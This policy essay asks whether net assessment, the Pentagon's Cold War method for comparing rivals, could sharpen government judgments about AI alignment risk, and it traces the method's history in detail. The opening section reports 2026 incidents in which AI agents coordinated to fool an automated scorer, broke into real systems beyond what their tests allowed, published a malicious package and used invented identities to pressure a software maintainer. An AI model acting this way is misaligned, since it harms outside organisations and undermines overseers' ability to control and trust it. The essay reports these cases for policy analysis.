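# Could Net Assessment Improve Government Judgments About AI Alignment Risk?

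## What must governments judge about AI alignment risk, and how do they judge it now?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is a minor example of misalignment. Alignment risk is the risk of serious harm, up to loss of human control, from an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers did not intend. Misuse is a different risk, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Governments tend to study the two together, and much of their testing so far concerns misuse.

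The subject came to governments' attention because the newest AI systems work as agents, which are programs that take a goal and carry out a long series of steps toward it, writing code and using the internet with little supervision. The companies and institutes that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier developers. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI; in China, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek come closest. A developer's or state's safety posture is what it does to keep its systems safe, including its testing, safeguards, security, staffing, rules, incentives and record in practice. Because a posture covers more than any single model, an official can learn rather little from one well-behaved release about whether the company behind it would notice a badly behaved one.

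The basic tool for finding out is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes a typical one in its *Incident Report* (2026). Testers build a "cyber range", a simulated computer network, and give an agent a task such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent then works by itself over many steps. The testers often switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to find out the most the model can do.

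### The judgments officials face

Governments face a deadline when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In mid-2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's testers played only a peripheral part in these decisions. They seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended more on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

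Officials must also judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tested safeguards against misuse in November 2026. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that GAO investigators got detailed plans for attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An equivalent finding for alignment risk would address whether a company's monitoring and isolation would work if a model did something harmful that nobody had asked for.

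Governments must also judge whether foreign developers are more or less careful than domestic ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came close to addressing this in a November report on Chinese models, where it warned that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. But none of the report's five findings compares how careful Chinese and American developers are. The findings cover how widely Americans use Chinese models, why they choose them, how much the models derive from American ones, what Beijing hopes to gain and what risks follow.

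Finally, governments must judge whether the overall danger is growing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says policymakers would need to know, among other things, how far American developers lead Chinese ones and whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker). It concludes that an expert team in government able to follow such questions "largely doesn't exist".

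### The break-ins of 2026

A run of incidents in the summer of 2026 gave a fair measure of how much officials knew.

In July, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later reviewed the transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An error had given many of the agents impossible tasks. The attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

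OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, and the government was in no position to notice it sooner. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company did not detect it until after the FBI had received word of it. A month later, Axios reported earlier warning signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration to open an independent investigation.

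No federal rule would have brought the facts out faster. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one, or who should investigate. Some states have laws, but they don't cover a case like Hugging Face. The European Union does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

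The Claude incidents exposed a weakness in relying on a company's first account. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it.

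In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. It had rerun the models from points within the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the evidence that the target was real was clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment, recklessness and a bias toward interpreting evidence in ways that let the task continue. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. An official who accepted the July account would have wrongly treated the incidents as a network configuration problem for more than a month.

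UK AISI had its own incident, which showed that even a specialist government body with privileged access can have an outdated view of the danger. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer refused. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and some of its prompts were faulty, so the numbers are a poor guide to ordinary use. But it admits that it had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not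 revisit that view quickly enough as the models improved.

### Where officials get their information

The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The center is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work use the older name.

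CAISI works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations with a focus on "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urge the White House to add it. They also warn that agreements on testing before release may miss the most powerful models, which companies often use internally first. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this concern, since an internal research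 model was its main driver.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, shows fairly well what an official assessment contains. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It scored 32% on 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in browser software, while GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. These results are valuable to an official worried about Chinese hacking, but they have almost no bearing on whether Kimi K3 would do such things unasked, or on how Moonshot would find out if it did.

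Limited funding explains part of this narrowness. CAISI has about $15 million this year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The administration has requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would come to a little under $90 million. The funding gap was wider in mid-2025, when CAISI had $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Neither body can compel a developer to do anything, but UK AISI also appears to get more from its access. Transformer notes that the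 documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic issued with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 kept that principle. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) explain. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capability and set the threshold for a covered model. A poorly aligned model with modest hacking skills could presumably fall below it. The White House finished the detailed framework in August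 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

CAISI's public output shrank at about the same time. On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Later that month Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House asking that CAISI's research be published where possible, and noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The pause did not cover everything, as NIST has since listed assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The public can therefore now follow CAISI's view of individual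 Chinese models more easily than its view of American ones, which makes the two harder to compare.

Because official testing is this thin, governments get much of what they know about alignment from developers. A company issues a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results. It may also publish accounts of incidents and risk reports, in which it argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Developers can examine their models more deeply than anyone else can. After finding the fourth Claude incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for others like it, and it examined the models' internal activations as well as their words. But the company decides what to look for and what to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs out of trust in institutions,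 without evidence that others can verify.

Outside evaluators supply some of that evidence, on terms that the developer largely sets. For the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's premises. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's agreement with METR allows more access. It provides eight weeks with an option to extend, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information. Officials comparing the two investigations will have to remember that the team investigating Anthropic could see much more.

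Intelligence reporting is the hardest of these sources to assess from outside. The House committee's report has a classified annex, so some relevant classified material exists. Rosen and Covino recommend that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a dedicated group to track rivals' computing infrastructure, model capabilities, research, talent and doctrine, but they do not include how rivals test and contain their models.

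### What the sources leave out

Most of this material covers one model or one developer at a time. A system card covers one release, the GAO tested four products at one point in time, and the METR and Redwood inquiry covered a single week at a single company. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a partial exception, since it documents dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Kimi K3 assessment is another, since it charts how the best American and Chinese models have improved over time, but only at hacking. A different kind of study would be needed to establish how the two countries' developers differ in staffing, rules and incentives, whether those differences last from year to year, and how one side's haste affects the other's caution. One candidate is net assessment, a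 method the Pentagon developed during the Cold War to compare long-term rivals, including its own side, and to diagnose where each is strong or weak rather than to forecast a single outcome.

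## What is net assessment, and how is one made?

Andrew Marshall, an economist, developed net assessment because he distrusted how his colleagues estimated Soviet military strength. He had joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, in 1949 and stayed for more than twenty years. Schutte (2012), in *Casting Net Assessment*, traces most of his ideas to that time, especially his work with Joseph Loftus, a former Air Force targeting analyst. The two men had clearance to read intelligence from intercepted communications, which few others at RAND had. They saw a wide gap between Soviet doctrine and what the Soviet armed forces did. For example, doctrine played down nuclear weapons, but nearly half of the country's concrete in the late 1940s went into nuclear and missile programmes.

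Marshall found a partial explanation in research on business firms by Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert. They argued that organisations rarely find the best option, because managers have incomplete information, departments want different things, and people tend to settle for what is good enough. Marshall thought the Soviet military probably worked the same way.

Marshall got a chance to apply the idea in government in November 1971, when President Nixon created a Net Assessment Group on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Marshall led the group, which made almost no progress for over a year. Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), a declassified file, contains Marshall's chronology of the delays. The group proposed a first study in August 1972, but the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, objected,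 partly because there was no well-understood method for doing one. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then postponed the matter until after the election. By March 1973 Marshall was listing "abandon" among five options. He also warned Kissinger that a committee on how to do net assessment was unlikely to produce much of value and was really a ploy to get the departments involved, but Kissinger ordered such a committee that same month.

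Nixon approved the committee's plan in June. In October James Schlesinger, the new defense secretary, made Marshall, a close friend from RAND, director of the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) at the Pentagon (Balzer 2024, *Knowing Your Enemy*).

### Marshall's definition, and the word "net"

Marshall's memorandum "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments" defined a net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. Besides equipment, it was to cover how each side trained, supplied and planned to use its forces, how well those forces would probably work in different conditions, and how each country's way of designing and buying weapons affected the weapons' price, quality and delivery time. The purpose was to diagnose where each side was efficient or wasteful, and where one had an advantage over the other.

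The memorandum's date is uncertain. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) gives 10 April 1973, but it gives the same date and archive number for another Marshall memorandum. Its main text also dates some of the same ideas to 1972. Marshall may well have written the memorandum in 1972, while the programme was stalled, and recirculated it in April 1973, when the committee was at work.

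In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) compares the term to net profit. A company's revenue doesn't show whether it is making money until someone subtracts the costs. Likewise, a count of one side's weapons shows little about the danger they pose until someone compares it with the other side's forces and allows for how both sides would use and maintain what they have. An army with thousands of tanks but few mechanics may soon have fewer working tanks than a smaller rival. In a 1966 paper, Marshall gave the example of 1940, when Germany defeated France and Britain in weeks although the two sides had roughly equal forces and equipment.

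Nobody does this subtraction automatically. The armed forces know their own plans, intelligence agencies know about the enemy, and each guards its information from the other. Bracken describes how this secrecy misled RAND in the 1950s. Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States. Only a handful of intelligence officials knew, and secrecy rules stopped them from telling anyone. RAND's analysts therefore overestimated the Soviet threat, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

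### Choosing the question

ONA never had a textbook for its work. Following Eliot Cohen, a former military assistant in the office, Skypek describes four "pillars" (trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios) and thinks their order is a matter of taste. Still, an analyst has to start by deciding what to compare.

Most net assessments are either geographical, such as the balance of forces in Northeast Asia, or functional, such as the balance in nuclear weapons or at sea. Assessors must also choose which question to answer. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) commissioned the first national net assessment. It called for a comparison of what the United States and the Soviet Union each had to spend to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces, rather than a prediction of who would win a war. For a rivalry that might last decades, this was arguably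 the better question, since a country that pays much more than its rival for the same army will eventually have trouble keeping up. The work began with the two countries' ground forces.

Marshall cared a great deal about this step. Schutte reports his conclusion that mediocre answers to good questions are worth more than splendid answers to poor ones. Bracken makes a similar point with a story about Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's leading experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official asked how that could be, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. (This is better evidence of the Pentagon's neglect than of the two juniors' expertise, but neglect was Kahn's point.)

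### Choosing measures: the naval assessment of 1974

The next step is to choose measures, and the convenient ones tend to mislead. Marshall discussed this problem at length in a memorandum to Rear Admiral Harry Train, now declassified as the Department of Defense's *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974). He agreed with the aim and general message of the Navy's comparison of the American and Soviet fleets, but he called its measures "rather crude" and warned that anyone moderately familiar with the subject could attack them.

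One chart compared the ships each side could attack with. The Navy's analysts had counted American aircraft carriers and Soviet missile ships one for one, as if they were equivalent, and had left out submarines armed with anti-ship torpedoes. The chart also showed the balance swinging dramatically toward the United States as soon as the Navy deployed Harpoon, a new anti-ship missile. Marshall asked why the Navy had not done this earlier if it was so easy, whether Harpoon was really that good, and whether the Soviets would do nothing in response.

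He admitted that he didn't know what should replace these measures. One idea was to plot how many tons of explosive each fleet could deliver at each distance from its ships. A missile ship's curve would drop sharply at the missile's maximum range, while a carrier's would slope down more gently because aircraft can fly further if they carry fewer bombs. Two very different fleets could go on one graph, and later versions could allow for the chance that a missile or aircraft would be shot down on the way. He was sure that counting ships understated the American lead in anti-submarine forces, and he suggested weighting each ship or aircraft by its chance of destroying a submarine in a standard situation.

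Other gaps did not involve weapons. Naval studies usually ignored allies and the other services, even though Air Force fighters in Iceland and Norway could destroy Soviet bombers before they got near the fleet. The two navies also had different jobs. The United States needed to keep sea lanes open and support its forces overseas, while the Soviet navy had the easier task of interfering. Equality with the Soviet fleet might therefore not be enough, and charts that tracked only relative trends could not show whether it was.

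Marshall also thought the Navy was judging its forces against the wrong war. Its planners favored a "War at Sea" scenario, in which the two fleets fought each other and neither side bombed ports. In that scenario the Americans won the fleet battles but lost ships to submarines, which suggested buying more anti-submarine forces. Those forces would not help much in the conflicts that seemed politically plausible in 1974, such as a short war in Europe or a clash in the eastern Mediterranean. For those conflicts, the Navy would need more ships and aircraft that could attack.

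Some of Marshall's corrections made the Americans look better. The Navy had said that the Soviets could outbuild the United States. Marshall looked up the tonnage for 1968 to 1972, a lean period for the US Navy, and found that the United States had built about 1.5 million tons of naval ships and the Soviet Union about half a million.

The memorandum is useful because it shows the work half done. Marshall believed a general conclusion but didn't think the measures he had could support it. He asked for years of further work on the measures and kept the conclusion in the meantime, so a sceptic could fairly ask what it was based on.

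### Collecting trends and finding asymmetries

After choosing the measures, the analyst collects figures for both sides over as many years as possible, because yearly changes are often too small to cause concern. In Bracken's example, China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later, although its forces changed little from one year to the next. Skypek gives a hypothetical case in which the balance shifts suddenly. A country buys combat aircraft for ten years but can't afford precision weapons for them. Then its economy grows, it buys the weapons, and it quickly gains strength relative to its neighbour. An analyst who had followed both trends would have seen that the country needed only the weapons to change the balance.

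Figures for one's own side can help in interpreting the rival's. While working on Soviet programmes, Marshall studied how well the US Air Force predicted the cost of its own new weapons. He and W. H. Meckling found that costs commonly rose by 20 to 30 percent and development took a third to a half longer than planned. Those findings were a reason not to assume that Soviet projects ran on schedule. But such figures can be hard to get. Skypek cites complaints by Stephen Rosen, another former ONA staff member, that much of the Pentagon's own data was imprecise or out of date, and by Cohen that the armed services disliked giving a civilian office evidence of their weaknesses.

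The trends help to reveal asymmetries, which are lasting differences between rivals in aims, resources, organisation or habits that affect their competition. Soviet air defence is the standard example. Balzer explains that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had a separate and prestigious air defence service, and that its leaders vividly remembered German air raids on Moscow. From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviets spent more on air defence than on the long-range forces that could strike America. A simple comparison of strength would list this as a Soviet advantage in one category and a disadvantage in another. Marshall and Schlesinger were more interested in the spending habit itself, because the United States might be able to encourage the Soviets to keep spending on something that threatened Americans very little.

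An organisation can easily miss an asymmetry by studying the wrong rival. Bracken writes that General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler closely in the 1970s. All three companies used the same technology, bought the same steel and hired from the same labour markets. Toyota and Nissan, which ran their factories and inventories in a fundamentally different way, took General Motors' customers.

### Studying how organisations behave: the Soviet bomber bases

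An analyst who finds a pattern in a rival's behaviour still has to explain it, and it is easy to assume wrongly that somebody planned it. Three RAND social scientists made this mistake in August 1954, when they tried to predict where the Soviet Union would base its long-range bombers.

According to Schutte, they considered the distance from a base to its targets, to good entry points into enemy airspace, to enemy air power and to supplies, as well as weather and terrain. The best combination was in Western Siberia, along the Trans-Siberian Railway and deep inside the country, so they expected the bombers to go there.

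Marshall and Loftus asked them why March Air Force Base, about 80 miles east of RAND's offices in California, was where it was. The answer had little to do with the Soviet Union. The United States had settled the locations of its air bases in the 1920s, when planes could not fly far and the main worry was defending the border. The Soviet air force had a history too. It had built runways near the edges of the country before it had long-range aircraft, and it was likely to go on using them even though they were more exposed to attack. Most of the RAND analysts were unmoved. (Schutte takes the story from interviews Marshall gave about forty years later, so it comes from the man who won the argument.)

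The error is easier to understand alongside RAND's work on American bases. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) weighed practically the same four distances, which made good sense because they were analysing how the US Air Force should base its bombers. The three social scientists took a method for deciding what an air force should do and used it to predict what a foreign air force would do. The mistake about the bomber engines came from a missing fact, but in this case better facts about distances and terrain would have made the social scientists more confident without making their prediction more accurate.

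By the late 1960s Marshall had turned the lesson into a few general propositions about Soviet forces. The interests of particular parts of the military would shape what the country built. Secrecy would make this worse than in the West, since fewer people could see and question a decision. Each part would defend its share of the budget, usually successfully, and the mechanics of the budget process would also affect the result. Bracken notes, for example, that Soviet design bureaus with political connections or famous engineers consistently got more than their share of the money, so an analyst who assumed that a grand strategy lay behind every new weapon would be mistaken.

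Analysts can rely too much on habit to explain Soviet choices. Balzer, who admires Schlesinger and Marshall, accepts that technical limits explain part of what the Soviets did. Their first intercontinental missile was so unsuitable that they cut the programme short and put the resources into shorter-range missiles. A perfectly rational planner might have had to do the same. The distinction matters for forecasting, because a habit may last for decades, while one good design can remove a technical limit. The Soviets built a huge intercontinental force in the late 1960s, after technical breakthroughs.

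### Seeing the balance as each side sees it

The bomber study is a case of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, probably made the most consequential mistake of this kind. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he concluded that nuclear superiority was pointless, and he assumed that Soviet leaders had concluded the same. In 1965 he said publicly that they had given up on matching American numbers. The United States levelled off at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones. By 1975, according to Balzer, the Soviets had 1,572 and 815.

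A net assessment is therefore supposed to include at least two pictures of the balance, one from each side's point of view. When Schlesinger appointed Marshall, he asked him to study what the Soviets paid attention to about American forces, and what earned the United States "high scores in their books". Marshall expected Soviet planners to assume different wars, pursue different aims and measure success differently from American planners. His research found that the top Soviet leaders focused heavily on "counterforce", meaning attacks on military targets such as missile silos. An American analyst who counted only how many cities each side could destroy would have missed what worried those leaders.

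These perceptions can be wrong and still matter. Bracken recalls that in 1941 the journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders in six countries and reported, as something everyone knew, that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. That had been true for nearly a century, but within a few months Japan showed that it no longer was. An analyst would have needed to record opinions to explain why governments acted as they did that summer, and the actual forces to avoid being as surprised as Gunther.

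### Running scenarios and wargames

Analysts then use scenarios to see how the balance might develop, often over twenty to twenty-five years. A scenario is a plausible course of events worked out in some detail, not a prediction. In a wargame, people act out a scenario: a Red team plays the rival, a Blue team plays one's own side, and a Control team referees. Skypek thinks this protects against mirror-imaging because players have to look at the situation from the other side. That seems partly right, but an American Red team that knows little about the rival will presumably make the choices Americans would make.

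Marshall had used wargames at RAND and valued them, but he did not much trust their results. In the naval memorandum he noted that games and large analytical studies produced different results from the Navy's charts. He thought the difference was useful because it could show whether the charts measured the right things. But he was sceptical of the games' assumptions, which, like the charts, usually left out allies and the other services.

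ONA's analysts have generally avoided large computer models. Bracken objects that modellers choose assumptions that make the model easier to build, then say too little about the uncertainty in its relationships. He does not think that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, has helped much either. He prefers simple models and figures, followed by long thought about what they mean.

### Stating the diagnosis

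A net assessment is a diagnosis that explains where each side is strong or weak and why, without recommending a policy. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* put into effect an interdepartmental committee's plan in which diagnosis was an assessment's primary role. Marshall wanted senior officials to learn from an assessment whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what was causing it. Skypek's sample outline ends with a list of questions that still need work.

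Leaving out the recommendation helps keep the comparison fair, because an office that is promoting a particular missile has a reason to skew the comparison in its favour. In practice, though, assessment and advice are hard to separate. Marshall himself gave what most people would call advice at the end of his comments on the naval assessment, where he told the Navy not to rely on Harpoon alone and to look at whole families of weapons, drawing on the American lead in computers, electro-optics and lasers.

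### How it differs from other kinds of analysis

An intelligence estimate of Soviet submarines in 1974 would cover how many there were, what they could do and perhaps what Moscow wanted them for. It would leave out the American navy, because intelligence agencies study foreign countries. When Marshall explained his plans to Kissinger in May 1973, he said the main difference was that a net assessment would also take American forces, programmes and policies as inputs. Including these also made net assessment unwelcome. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that civilians had no business producing military assessments.

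Systems analysis, which McNamara's staff had brought to the Pentagon, largely from RAND, compares the costs and effects of different ways to reach a fixed goal. The official could use it to work out which mix of ships and aircraft would sink the most submarines for a given budget. It works well when somebody has already defined the problem properly, but it is less useful for deciding whether sinking submarines is the right goal. Bracken also argues that it usually ignored bureaucratic behaviour, which he thinks is a large part of why real forces look the way they do.

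A risk assessment would give the official a list of things that could go wrong, such as the loss of a convoy, with a judgment of how likely and how harmful each would be. He could use it to decide which dangers to deal with first. It need not involve a rival, and if it does, it may treat the rival as a fixed hazard, like the weather, even though a rival watches what you do and responds.

A forecaster, finally, might tell him how many submarines the Soviets would have in 1984. Net assessment avoids such point forecasts, which state the future as a single outcome, date or number. The separation is less complete than it sounds, since Marshall had spent years at RAND projecting Soviet forces five to seven years ahead. In 1961 he, Loftus and a colleague urged the CIA to project several alternative Soviet forces instead of one. (Whether a judgment about the future should also carry a probability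 is a separate dispute.)

An official who had the time would find all of these useful. An analyst making a net assessment of the same problem would use them to judge whether the United States could still do what it needed to do at sea, whether that was getting harder, and whether the cause was Soviet shipbuilding or American choices.

### A method, or the skill of a few people?

In 1972 Laird complained that nobody had a clear method for net assessment, and the complaint never quite went away. Moorer repeated it the next year, and Marshall didn't really deny it. Marshall believed that the analytical tools he needed did not yet exist, and he wrote that the most productive resource for the work was "sustained hard intellectual effort". That is surely true, but it is true of most kinds of difficult work and doesn't help a new analyst.

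Definitions of net assessment mostly describe its subject. Cohen defines it as "the appraisal of military balances", and Rosen defines it as the analysis of how "national security establishments" interact in peace and war. An analyst could use either definition to decide what to study, but not to tell a good assessment from a bad one.

Bracken makes the best case that other people can learn net assessment. He calls it a "practice", like managing a business, rather than an art or a science, and says it consists of skills that people can improve. He names six habits of mind: attending to how rivals interact, taking a long view, looking for neglected problems, expecting bureaucratic behaviour, looking for asymmetries, and remembering that a strategy has many parts. This advice is sensible, and following it would have prevented the bomber-basing mistake. But he also compares the work to Wall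 Street, where everyone has roughly the same information and some people make far more money than others. That comparison could just as easily support the opposite view, that a few people have a gift for the work or, on Wall Street at least, have been lucky.

Skypek similarly offers pillars and an outline that anyone could copy, but he also says that the assessor has wide creative licence and that people learn the craft more through apprenticeship than through study. Cohen also thought the work took time to learn. He wanted civilians in charge partly because military officers change jobs every two or three years, which is too short a time for this work. An office that depends on long experience can still do real work, as a hospital does, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

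The obvious test of the method would be to give two teams the same evidence, keep them apart, and see whether they reached the same diagnosis. Neither Bracken nor Skypek reports that anyone has tried it. Two competent teams would probably agree on shipbuilding tonnage, or notice that a chart leaves out half the submarines. They might well disagree about which war to plan for, or how much of a rival's behaviour comes from habit, and Marshall's conclusions depended most on those judgments. It is also hard to tell from ONA's history how much of its work depended on the method and how much on Marshall himself, because he ran the office from 1973 until 2015.

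## Did net assessment improve government judgments in the past?

ONA's supporters credit it with four main achievements: a more accurate estimate of what the Soviet military cost, the insight that American bombers could draw Moscow into wasteful spending on air defence, early recognition of how precision weapons would change war, and early attention to China. Andrew Krepinevich, an ONA alumnus, argues for all four in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), written after the defense secretary ordered the office closed. Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, is much less impressed. His *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014) reviews a biography of Marshall by Krepinevich and another alumnus, Barry Watts, and compares it to the lives of the saints.

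### What the Soviet military cost

In the early 1970s the CIA's figures for Soviet military spending seemed inconsistent. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* estimated that Soviet defence programmes in 1974 would have cost about $93 billion at American prices, 20 percent more than the United States spent. The Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one, yet the CIA believed that each country devoted about 6 percent of its output to defence. A country that spends 1.2 times as much from an economy half the size should be devoting 2.4 times as large a share of its output, or over 14 percent.

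This calculation isn't quite legitimate, as Marshall knew. In September 1975 he sent a paper on the problem to the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In it, the Office of Net Assessment (1975) explained that the burden has to be calculated in roubles because it is meant to show what Soviet society gave up. The CIA estimated many costs in dollars, then converted them to roubles using ratios that reflected how efficient it thought each Soviet industry was. If Soviet arms factories were far more efficient than the rest of the economy, a tank would be cheap by Soviet standards, and the burden could be as low as the CIA's 6 to 8 percent.

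Marshall thought 10 to 20 percent was more likely. New intelligence suggested that the arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed. He also listed costs that the official prices hid. The military took the best scientists, but wages only partly reflected their quality. Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly allocated overheads in proportion to labour costs, which shifted expenses onto the civilian side. Other ministries and organisations paid for teenagers' military training, which employed an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 full-time or part-time instructors. Nearly all of these errors made the burden look smaller than it was.

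The official estimates then moved toward his. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article from the period, reports that the agency raised its figure to 11–13 percent for 1970–1975. The British defence secretary told Parliament that his government had also revised its estimate, to 11 or 12 percent (Hansard, 1976). A CIA paper from the mid-1980s gave about 14 percent. By 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had agreed on 15–17 percent for the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

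Nobody has established the true figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* collected the claims made in 1989, which ranged from 3 percent (the Soviet defence minister) through 9 percent (Mikhail Gorbachev) to 23 percent or more (the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American group). Krepinevich writes that data released after the Cold War showed a burden even higher than the CIA's later estimates. Marshall was therefore right that 6 to 8 percent was too low. His wide range helped, since it included every official American estimate for the next decade. But he said openly that the uncertainty was considerable, and he didn't know enough to give a narrower range.

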